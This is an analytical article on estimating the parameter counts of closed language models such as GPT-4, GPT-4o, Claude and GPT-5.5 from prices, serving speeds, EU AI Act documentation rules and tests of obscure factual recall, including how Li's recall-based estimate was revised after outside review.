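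The higher-ranked figures don't show a consistent decline in size. Whichever figure is used for GPT-4, Grok 3 was larger and Grok 4.20 was smaller. No leak or statement from anyone with known access gives a number for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the models at the centre of Erdil's argument. The closest is Amodei's description of Sonnet as "mid-sized".

### What regulators can learn

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must keep technical documentation that includes the model's architecture, number of parameters and training compute (Annex XI). The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, including figures that are not public. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on a developer that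 withholds the documentation or supplies false information.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models released earlier, developers have until 2 August 2027. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Grok 4, the models whose sizes outsiders have argued about most, all came out before the cut-off, so regulators may have to wait until the later deadline for information about them.

The public doesn't see the documentation because the act treats it as confidential. Officials who receive it must protect trade secrets, and developers can reasonably argue that a parameter count is one, since it would help a competitor work out their costs. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, but it covers the data, not the model's size. The act's stricter rules for models with "systemic risk" apply by default above 10²⁵ operations of training compute, so membership in that category is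 only weak evidence of a model's parameter count.

Under Annex XII, companies that build a developer's model into their own products are also entitled to documentation that includes the number of parameters. The act lets developers protect confidential business information in that documentation, so these companies may get less detail than regulators do.

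## Estimating size from price and speed

Leaks about closed models are rare, but developers that sell access to their models publish prices, and any customer can measure the models' speed. Larger models are generally slower and cost more to run, so Erdil used price and speed to make the December 2024 estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But both also depend on a developer's chips, software and profit margin, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

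### Why larger models are slower

A model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the parameters from memory again. Suppose a company runs GPT-4 on 16 NVIDIA H200 chips, stores each parameter in 8 bits, and serves enough requests at once that each pass through the model uses every expert. If the leaked size is right, the chips read 1.8 terabytes per pass. Each chip reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so together they read 76.8 terabytes a second. A pass therefore takes at least 23.4 milliseconds, and each user gets at most 43 tokens a second. On the same chips, a model with 225 billion parameters, an eighth of the size, would give each user at most about 340 tokens a second.

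Real speeds are lower, and the gap between the two models is narrower. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes that chips sustain about 75 percent of their advertised memory speed, and adds the time they spend waiting for each other. Chips that share a model must combine their partial results about four times per layer, and each exchange takes time however little data it carries. The paper's formulas are for the H100, but the H200 has similar links. For 16 chips in two servers, the formulas give about 18 microseconds per exchange. GPT-4 reportedly has 120 layers, so the exchanges add 8.6 milliseconds to every pass.

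| | 1.8 trillion parameters | 225 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time at full memory speed | 23.4 ms | 2.9 ms |
| Ceiling on speed | 43 tokens a second | 341 tokens a second |
| Reading time at 75% of full speed | 31.3 ms | 3.9 ms |
| Delay from 480 exchanges | 8.6 ms | 8.6 ms |
| Resulting speed | 25 tokens a second | 80 tokens a second |

With the delays included, the smaller model is only about three times as fast. The table gives both models 120 layers, but a smaller model would probably have fewer. With 71 layers, it would reach about 110 tokens a second.

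For dense models, Erdil found that speed falls roughly with the square root of the parameter count. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. At their fastest, the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Estimating size from speed therefore means squaring the speed ratio, which also squares any error in it. Overestimating a model's speed by a factor of 1.5 makes the size estimate 2.25 times too small.

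### Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o

Erdil started from these prices and speeds, which apply to requests with short prompts.

| Model, as sold in December 2024 | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | not given |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | up to 55 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | $10 | 100 to 150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 |

GPT-4o cost a sixth as much as GPT-4 and ran about twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, so it was probably much smaller. To estimate the difference in size, Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model of serving costs and calculated how cheaply H200 chips could run GPT-4 and several scaled-down versions of it at a given speed. Erdil valued each chip at $3 an hour, the income a company gives up by not using the chip for something else.

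Erdil then looked for a version that could comfortably exceed 100 tokens a second and still leave OpenAI a profit at $10. The best match was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or 225 billion parameters, which Erdil rounded to 200 billion. Erdil wrote that the estimate "could easily be off by a factor of 2", which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion, but gave no probability for that range.

The square-root rule gives a rough check. If GPT-4 Turbo was as large as GPT-4, the speeds in the table imply that GPT-4o is 3.3 to 7.4 times smaller, with about 240 to 540 billion parameters. This range overlaps with Erdil's, but the rule is for dense models, and GPT-4 was reportedly an MoE model.

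Calculations in Erdil's 2025 paper make it hard to believe that GPT-4o was as large as GPT-4. Erdil calculates that GPT-4 could generate at most 106 tokens a second on H100 chips at 16 bits per parameter, with 460 chips working on a single request. At the paper's rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $2,400 per million tokens. Storing the parameters in 8 bits would raise the maximum speed by about a quarter. OpenAI could not have sold GPT-4o this way at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens.

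### The weaker case for Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Erdil's estimate of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends much more on guesswork. Sonnet was barely faster than GPT-4 Turbo, so the square-root rule would put it at more than 80 percent of Turbo's size. Erdil accepted that a very well optimised setup might serve even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's price and speed without a loss. He reached the lower figure of 400 billion by assuming that Anthropic charged well above cost.

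By the 2025 paper's figures, a company could have sold a model of GPT-4's size at Sonnet's price of $15 per million tokens and kept between 55 and 70 percent of that after paying for the chips. Erdil estimates that running GPT-4 at 61 tokens a second, using 100 H100s that handle 213 requests at once, would cost $4.53 per million tokens if each chip costs $2 an hour. At $3 an hour, the cost rises to $6.80.

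Erdil also noted that Sonnet hardly slowed down when a conversation reached 100,000 tokens. This is evidence that the chips had little stored context to read, but an efficient attention design can achieve that in a model of any size. In Erdil's calculations, DeepSeek V3 stores about 60 kilobytes of context per token and Mistral Large 2 stores 360, even though Mistral Large 2 has less than a fifth as many total parameters.

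Price and speed therefore don't show that Sonnet was smaller than GPT-4. Amodei's description of Sonnet as "mid-sized" is better evidence, and so is Anthropic's own price list. Claude 3 Opus cost $75 per million output tokens, five times as much as Sonnet, and models from the same company are likely to run on similar chips.

### Erdil's two forecasts

Erdil gave about an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and about a 60 percent chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold in three years.

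Erdil used "next-generation models" to mean GPT-5 and Claude 4 (or Claude 3.5 Opus), and expected them to be as large as GPT-4 or slightly larger. The first forecast is about most of these models, so one very large model can't show whether it was right. Prices are also weak evidence, because OpenAI charged the same for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o ($10 per million output tokens), and Anthropic charged the same for Claude Opus 4 as for Claude 3 Opus ($75).

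The second forecast runs until 2028, because its three years start with the release of the new models. Its prediction of less than tenfold growth would also be correct if sizes stayed flat or shrank. Erdil gave this prediction a 60 percent chance, which leaves a 40 percent chance of tenfold growth or more, so Erdil was far from certain that the earlier pace was over.

Press coverage left out much of this caution. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* gives the estimates of 200 and 400 billion parameters without the warning that they could be off by a factor of two. It also reports that the analysts predict growth of less than tenfold, without giving a probability.

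### What else changes price and speed

The cost per token depends heavily on batch size, the number of requests that share each read of the parameters. Sixteen H200s at $3 an hour each cost $48 an hour. Running the 1.8-trillion-parameter model at 25 tokens a second per user, they would produce a million tokens for about $530 with one user, $53 with ten users at once and $5.30 with a hundred, ignoring the time to read stored context. The tenfold difference between ten users and a hundred is larger than the price difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A model can therefore be cheap partly because many people use it.

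A model's speed depends on its number format as well as its parameter count, because parameters stored with more bits give the chip more bytes to read. Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B with 16-bit parameters costs $0.70 per million tokens at 83 tokens a second. With 4-bit parameters, the cost falls to $0.23 and the speed rises to 122 tokens a second. An outsider who assumed the wrong format could easily misjudge the model's size by a factor of two or three.

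In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If the draft model guesses four tokens at a time and the large model accepts each with a probability of 80 percent, Erdil's formula gives an average of (1 − 0.8⁴) / (1 − 0.8), or 2.95 tokens per pass. That would raise the speed of the 1.8-trillion-parameter model on 16 H200s from 25 to at most 74 tokens a second, which is faster than GPT-4 Turbo but slower than GPT-4o. In Erdil's fuller calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, the technique raises the speed from 35 to 71 tokens a second and the cost per token by only 12 percent.

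Erdil estimates that each new generation of NVIDIA chips up to the H100 raised speed by around 25 percent at the same cost per token. The GB200 rack brings a larger change. It reads 576 terabytes a second, so it could run the full 1.8-trillion-parameter model at up to 320 tokens a second, which is almost the ceiling for the 225-billion-parameter model on 16 H200s. Moving GPT-4 to a rack could therefore speed it up about as much as shrinking it eightfold.

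**Context length.** As a conversation grows, the chips have to read more stored context for every new token. Erdil estimates that for Mistral Large 2 at 100,000 tokens of context, this reading alone costs about $6 per million output tokens. It costs more than reading the parameters when more than seven requests share a batch. Most developers charge the same price per token over a wide range of lengths, so the price also depends on how long their customers' requests typically are.

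**The developer's choice of speed.** In July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced a Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship. The mode runs the model up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, "with no change in intelligence". By the square-root rule, the fast version would look like a model with less than a sixth of the parameters. A high speed at a low price therefore puts an upper limit on a model's size, but a low speed may only mean the developer chose to save on chips.

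Several companies often host the same open-weight model, and competition between them keeps prices near cost. Erdil found that hosts of Llama 3 models appeared to charge less than twice what their chips cost to rent. Nobody can host a closed model without its developer's permission, so the developer has more freedom to set the price.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of GPT-5.6, shows how much a price can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI cut its price by 80 percent three weeks after launch, from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that better software reduced serving costs by 20 percent and that improved speculative decoding made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. Together these would cut costs by about 30 percent. The company also reports large savings from spreading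 requests more evenly across its chips, but doesn't quantify them. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put OpenAI and Anthropic under pressure to justify their prices. A lower margin therefore probably accounts for part of the cut.

At launch, the flagship, Sol, cost 5 times as much as Luna. Three weeks later it cost 25 times as much, because Luna's price had fallen while Sol's had not changed. An outsider who estimated the models' relative sizes from price would have had to revise the estimate fivefold, with no sign that either model had changed size.

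### Total or active parameters

The method measures a mixture of total and active parameters that depends on how the developer serves the model. With a single request, GPT-4's leaked design would need only the 277 billion parameters active for each token, and 16 H200s could generate up to 277 tokens a second. With 32 requests at once, the chips would need about 99 percent of the expert parameters, and the maximum speed would fall to about 43 tokens a second. Speed under a normal load therefore depends more on total parameters.

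At very large batch sizes, a developer's costs depend on the number of active parameters. Each added request requires more arithmetic, and eventually the arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters from memory. By Erdil's formula, a dense model at 8 bits on H100s reaches this point at about 300 requests. The leaked GPT-4 design reaches it at about 2,000, because it reads 6.6 times as many parameters as it uses per token.

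Chips can process all of a prompt's tokens at the same time, unlike the tokens of an answer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models the effect for Kimi K2.6, which has 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, on a GB200 rack. With 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 simultaneous requests. With 25,000-token prompts, which are typical of coding agents, it becomes the limit at 130.

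In principle, then, the price of input tokens is a better guide to active parameters and the price of output tokens to total parameters, but companies don't seem to set prices this finely. OpenAI charged exactly six times as much for output as for input on GPT-5.4 and, after their July price cuts, on Luna and Terra, the mid-range version of GPT-5.6. Three models of different sizes are unlikely to have exactly the same cost ratio, so this looks like a pricing convention.

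DeepSeek V3 is a useful test because its size is public. The figures below are the speeds and costs Erdil calculated for H100s, all with 8-bit parameters and speculative decoding.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | all | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | all | 61 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 116 | $1.10 |

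If DeepSeek had kept the model's size secret, comparing its speed with that of Llama 3 70B would suggest a dense model of about 60 billion parameters. Comparing its cost with that of either Llama model would suggest around 300 billion. Both estimates lie between the active and total parameter counts, but they differ by a factor of five.

Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters by comparing it with scaled-down versions of GPT-4, which was reportedly much less sparse than DeepSeek V3. But a model like DeepSeek V3 would also have matched GPT-4o's speed, and at $10 per million tokens it would have left a margin of nearly 90 percent. GPT-4o could therefore have had more than three times as many total parameters as Erdil estimated, well outside the factor of two. Even then, it would have been little more than a third of GPT-4's leaked size, so the conclusion that GPT-4o was smaller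 than GPT-4 is much safer than the 200 billion figure.

### GPT-4.5 and the Opus price cut

OpenAI's prices extend the comparison to 2026. The last column gives a naive estimate of each model's size, which assumes that price is proportional to size and that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters.

| Released | Model | Price per million output tokens | Naive size |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $60 | 1.8 trillion |
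| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | 0.9 trillion |
| November 2024 version | GPT-4o | $10 | 0.3 trillion |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | $150 | 4.5 trillion |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $10 | 0.3 trillion |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | $15 | 0.45 trillion |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $30 | 0.9 trillion |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 0.9 trillion |

GPT-4.5 is the clearest case. It cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o, which OpenAI was still selling, and 2.5 times as much as GPT-4 had, even though chips had improved since 2023. OpenAI may have set the price high to limit demand while it was short of chips. But it would have had little reason to do that if the model were cheap to run, so GPT-4.5 was very probably larger than GPT-4. A precise figure is harder to justify, because scaling by price from Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o gives 3 trillion, while scaling from GPT-4 gives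 4.5 trillion.

Anthropic cut its price in November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5 at $25 per million output tokens, down from $75 for its predecessor, Opus 4.1. This threefold cut is compatible with a smaller model, one of the same size, or even a somewhat larger one. If Erdil's reasoning about GPT-4o applied here, Opus 4.5 might be about a third of the size of Opus 4.1, but the price could also have fallen for other reasons. Anthropic's hardware by then had far more memory than an eight-chip NVIDIA server, which would have made a large model cheaper to serve. Anthropic also had to compete with GPT-5, which cost $10. OpenAI later cut Luna's price by more than Anthropic had cut Opus's, without announcing a new model.

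### The flagships of 2026

Taken at face value, the table implies that OpenAI's 2026 flagships are half the size of GPT-4 or smaller. That estimate is probably too low, because serving a model of a given size has become cheaper. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives some idea of the change. It lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.

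A comparison with a model of known size from the same year avoids this problem. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guessed that Moonshot sold K2.6 at close to cost and that OpenAI had a 50% gross margin. On those assumptions, K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5 but probably larger than GPT-5.4 mini, which had a similar price.

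Epoch AI did not go beyond this ranking. If cost were proportional to total parameters, the comparison would also give an estimate of GPT-5.5's size, but that estimate would depend almost entirely on the margin.

| Gross margin on GPT-5.5 | Cost per million output tokens | Implied total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | 7.5 trillion |
| 25% | $22.50 | 5.6 trillion |
| 50% | $15 | 3.8 trillion |
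| 75% | $7.50 | 1.9 trillion |
| 90% | $3 | 0.75 trillion |

At any margin up to about 75 percent, GPT-5.5 would be larger than the leaked size of GPT-4. That is some evidence of growth, but the calculation ignores active parameters and assumes that OpenAI serves models no more cheaply than Moonshot does. If OpenAI serves a model of a given size at half Moonshot's cost, every size in the last column doubles.

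The same arithmetic can check Musk's claim that Claude Opus has 5 trillion parameters. At Moonshot's cost per parameter, serving a model that large would cost $20 per million output tokens, leaving Anthropic a 20 percent margin on its $25 price. If Anthropic's margin were 50 percent, Opus would have about 3.1 trillion parameters. Musk's figure therefore looks a little high on price alone, but Anthropic would need to be only 1.6 times as efficient as Moonshot to serve a 5-trillion-parameter model at that margin.

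Speed is even weaker evidence of these models' size. In spot checks in May 2026, Epoch AI found Kimi K2.6 running at around 35 tokens a second on Moonshot's own service, GPT-5.5 at 30 to 35, Claude Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60. Yet one GB200 rack can read K2.6's parameters, at 4 bits each, in 0.87 milliseconds. That would allow more than 1,100 tokens a second, over 30 times the speed Moonshot's customers got.

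Part of the gap comes from hardware and software. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same core design. It found that the chips used only about 30 percent of their memory speed and that each token took an extra 5 milliseconds regardless of batch size. With these corrections, a lightly loaded rack would produce about 127 tokens a second. The rest of the gap probably comes from larger batches, longer contexts and different chips.

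The fixed delay also makes speed less sensitive to size. On the same assumptions, a model with twice as many parameters as K2.6 would produce about 93 tokens a second, only 27 percent fewer. A developer can change speed that much just by adjusting the batch size.

OpenAI's flagship price tripled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, while serving a given model was getting cheaper. This is the best evidence in the price lists that OpenAI's flagships grew during this period. But scarcity could also have raised the price. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply them only 3.4-fold, and expected the price of access to the largest models to rise as a result.

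### The falling cost of a given score

AI has become cheaper much faster than these flagship prices suggest. The cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

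The rate of decline varies widely with the test and the score. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another.

The cost of reaching a given score depends on model size, but also on chips, serving software, competition and the number of tokens a model uses on each question. This decline therefore doesn't show how much models have shrunk. If shrinking models alone had caused the 13-fold yearly decline, a model as good as GPT-4 would have needed about 800 million parameters by 2026, roughly half as many as GPT-2. Roodman and Bye also looked for the cheapest way to reach each score, which is usually an efficient model. Their trend is weak evidence of the size of the flagships, which set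 new records at whatever price customers will pay.

Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* reports that Luna at its highest reasoning setting matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 on Artificial Analysis's index of benchmark results. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship about four months earlier, cost $15 per million output tokens. Luna launched at $6, a 2.5-fold drop that may come partly from a smaller model. Three weeks later, OpenAI cut Luna's price by another factor of 5, to $1.20, making the total drop 12.5-fold.

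## Estimating size from the facts a model knows

How a developer serves a model affects its price and speed but hardly affects what it knows. In April 2026, Li, of Pine AI, used this to estimate the sizes of closed models from their answers to obscure factual questions. In the first version of the paper, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers then found problems with the scoring and the questions, and a revision in July lowered the estimate to 4.7 trillion. Under the revised method, GPT-4o also comes out smaller than GPT-4, but by much less than Erdil thought.

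### Why obscure facts reveal size

A model has to store the year a provincial museum opened, because it can't work the year out as it can the answer to an arithmetic problem. Li calls such facts incompressible. Better training may pack a skill into fewer parameters, but storing a year between 1500 and 2025 always takes about 9 bits, enough to pick out one of roughly 500 possibilities.

Experiments suggest that language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Li cites an estimate of 3.6 bits by Morris and colleagues (2025). Earlier, Allen-Zhu and a different Li found about 2 bits using invented biographies. At 2 bits per parameter, storing a founding year takes four or five parameters.

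This limit is of little use by itself, because even 1,400 founding years would fit into about 6,300 parameters. The method relies on how often facts appear in text. A few facts appear on the web constantly and a huge number almost never, and larger models learn more of the rare ones. So if the questions range widely in obscurity, the share of right answers should rise by roughly the same amount each time a model gets ten times larger. Kandpal and colleagues (2023), whom Li cites, had already found this pattern in BLOOM, a family of open models.

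### The 1,400 questions

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by trying them on six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs to the tier of the first reference model that answers it correctly, or to tier 7 if none does.

| Tier | Example | First reference model to answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | Qwen 2.5 7B |
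| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | Qwen 3 32B |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | Qwen 3 235B |
| 5 | Founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unknown) |
| 7 | Country where the mountain Tadekho Hill lies | none |

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, nearly all for the easier tiers, because a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know. Another 557 come from Wikidata, an open database, and most of those ask for founding years. A further 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. Li added the remaining 97 to fill gaps in the easier tiers.

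Gemini 3 Flash marks each answer as right, wrong or a refusal, with half marks for naming a researcher's field without supporting detail. A model's score is the average of its seven tier scores.

Using models to sort the questions inflates those models' scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 94 percent of tier 6 right, because the tier consists of questions it had already answered correctly. The formula gives an estimate of 7.3 trillion parameters for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Li advises against using the method on any of the reference models.

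### The fit on open models

For the revised version, Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(total parameters in billions) + 0.242.

A model with 100 billion parameters should score 56 percent, and one with 1 trillion should score 72 percent. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li measures its score and solves the formula for the number of parameters. A change in scoring that adds one percentage point raises the estimate by 16 percent, and one that adds five points doubles it.

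Li checked the formula by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86 percent of the predictions were within a factor of 3. The 90 percent prediction interval runs from a factor of 3.2 below the estimate to a factor of 3.2 above it.

For large models, that interval looks too narrow. Li's full results contain 100 readings of open-weight models with published sizes, and 14 of them are off by more than a factor of 3.2. Among the 44 readings of models with at least 100 billion parameters, nine are, and seven of those nine are too low. (Li left some models out of the fit because they refused too often or because later training had damaged their recall.)

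The estimates for DeepSeek's V4 models are among the least accurate. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but is estimated at 181 billion with reasoning turned off and 2.2 trillion with reasoning turned on. V4 Flash has 284 billion, but is estimated at 1.5 trillion.

Total parameters predict an MoE model's score better than active parameters do, but the difference in practice is modest. In the first version, the median error was 1.49 for estimates based on total parameters and 1.69 for those based on active parameters.

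In an independent test, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026, *Predictable Confabulations*) also found that recall rose with the logarithm of model size. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used software to check whether the references were real. MoE models followed the same trend when plotted by total parameters. Model size and the amount of published work on a topic together accounted for 60 percent of the variation in recall across 16 dense models from four families, and for 74 to 94 percent within single families.

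Models of the same size from different families can therefore recall different amounts, so it should be safer to compare two OpenAI models with each other than with open-weight models. Recall also depends on training data. Smith and colleagues found that having ten times as many published works on a topic raised the score by about as much as making a Llama model 2.3 times larger. A model whose training text covers provincial museums and computer scientists well will look larger than it is.

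### From 9.7 trillion to 4.7 trillion

The first version gave GPT-5.5 a 90 percent interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion parameters, but the figure that spread online was the central estimate of 9.7 trillion. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a wrong guess scored lower than saying "I don't know". A small model that guessed at every question could therefore score below zero on the hard tiers. According to the paper, these negative scores counted in full, but the two outside researchers re-ran the code and found that it raised them to zero.

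This hidden floor makes a large difference. The table applies the three scoring rules to the tier results in Li's revised paper.

| Model | No penalty | One-point penalty, with floor | One-point penalty, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 47% | 32% | −7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 63% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 74% | 66% |

Gemma 3 27B, a small open-weight model from Google, answered nearly every hard question and got most of them wrong. The floor adds 38 points to its score but only 7 to GPT-5.5's. This narrows the gap between the scores of small and large models and flattens the line through them, so each extra point in a closed model's score corresponds to a larger increase in size.

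The outside researchers also flagged 131 of the questions, or 9 percent, as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several people or places shared a name. After removing those questions and the floor, they got an estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with an interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They took this as evidence that the estimates were too sensitive to the choice of method to be reliable, and didn't propose it as the true size.

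Li accepted the criticism. An AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and nobody else had reviewed them before publication. Li also tried other combinations of penalty, floor and open models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

The July version drops the penalty. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero, so no tier score can be negative and the floor no longer matters. Li also corrected the faulty questions. On the revised questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 still depends heavily on the scoring rule:

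| Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor | Variation explained by size | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no effect | 91% | 4.7 trillion |
| Half a point | yes | 94% | 4.6 trillion |
| Half a point | no | 91% | 2.2 trillion |
| One point | yes | 93% | 4.9 trillion |
| One point | no | 83% | 1.5 trillion |
| Two points | yes | 92% | 4.4 trillion |
| Two points | no | 72% | 1.0 trillion |

With the original questions and open models, dropping the penalty lowered the estimate from 9.7 trillion to 7.6 trillion. This is only part of the total fall, so the changes to the questions and to the set of open models account for most of the rest.

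Li defends the new rule by arguing that it leaves nothing to tune towards a preferred answer. That is a fair reason, since several rules fit the open models about equally well. But the new rule is biased against models that refuse when unsure, which now look smaller than models that guess. With the floor in place, raising the penalty from zero to two points raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.54 to 1.5 trillion parameters and lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1, which guesses freely, from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion.

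### Whether newer models store facts more efficiently

Comparing models from different years only works if a parameter holds about as much knowledge in an old model as in a new one. For many skills, though, newer models need fewer parameters. According to the Densing Law, a trend found in open models, the size needed for a given level of capability halves about every three and a half months.

Li tested whether the same is true of facts, using 100 measurements of open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Under the Densing Law, they should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The first version had found a similarly flat trend, which remained when the outside researchers allowed for differences between developers and between model families.

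This rules out factual knowledge improving anywhere near as fast as the Densing Law, but not a slower improvement. At the upper end of the interval, the model size needed for a given set of facts would still fall by almost half each year.

The result also helps to explain why published exam scores are a poor guide to size. Li compared developers' reported scores for open-weight models with the models' parameter counts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, size explained only 52 percent of the variation among 30 models, and scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. For MMLU, the figures were 71 percent and 0.6 points. Results on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, were much closer to those on Li's test. Size explained 90 percent of the variation, and scores at a fixed size showed almost no trend over time, although only ten models had published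 scores.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

GPT-4 scored 68.6 percent on the revised test. Solving the formula gives (0.686 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 2.79, and 10 to the power of 2.79 is about 620, or 620 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 65.4 percent, which gives about 390 billion. By this measure, GPT-4o is smaller than GPT-4 by a factor of 1.6, whereas Erdil had inferred a factor of eight from price and speed.

The intervals are wide enough to include the figures Erdil used. GPT-4's runs from 0.19 to 2.0 trillion, which just includes the leaked 1.8 trillion, and GPT-4o's runs from 0.12 to 1.2 trillion, which includes Erdil's 200 billion. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the ratio between the models' sizes is uncertain by a factor of about 5, so GPT-4o could be anything from an eighth of GPT-4's size to three times as large. The true range is probably narrower, because estimates for two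 models from one developer are likely to share some of the same errors, but nobody knows how much narrower.

Whether GPT-4o is estimated to be larger or smaller than GPT-4 depends on the scoring. The first version of Li's paper estimated GPT-4 at 666 billion parameters and GPT-4o at 720 billion. A penalty for wrong answers favors GPT-4o because it is more cautious. In tier 5, GPT-4 got 67 percent of the questions right and 9 percent wrong, while GPT-4o got 56 percent right and 2 percent wrong. Most of the rest were refusals. Some of GPT-4o's lower score therefore probably comes from caution, and the real difference in knowledge may be even smaller than the revised estimate implies.

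But GPT-4o could store nearly as many facts as GPT-4 and still be much smaller. According to the leaks, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, or only 7 per total parameter. If many rare facts appeared too seldom in that data for GPT-4 to store them well, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, that could explain why estimating its size from the facts it stores gives only a third of the leaked figure.

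The estimate for GPT-4o could also be too high. The method puts DeepSeek V4 Flash, an efficient model, at 5.4 times its true size, and the same error would mean GPT-4o has only 72 billion parameters. The gap between the two models would also be wider if models have slowly become more efficient at storing facts. At the top of Li's interval for that improvement, 14 months of progress would increase the gap from a factor of 1.6 to 3.3.

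Recall is therefore weak evidence against an eightfold reduction. It is even less useful for judging Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the other model in Erdil's argument, because Li didn't test it. The estimate for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 1.1 trillion parameters with reasoning turned off and 225 billion with it turned on.

### From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5

Later models score higher than GPT-4, though scores have not risen steadily. The estimates below come from the revised formula. Where Li lists a model both with and without extra reasoning, the figures are for the version without it.

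| Model | Score | Estimated total parameters | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.6% | 0.62 trillion | 0.19 to 2.0 trillion |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.2% | 1.0 trillion | 0.33 to 3.3 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 65.4% | 0.39 trillion | 0.12 to 1.2 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 0.67 to 6.9 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 75.8% | 1.8 trillion | 0.55 to 5.6 trillion |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.7% | 0.63 trillion | 0.20 to 2.0 trillion |
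| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.33 to 3.4 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.1 trillion |

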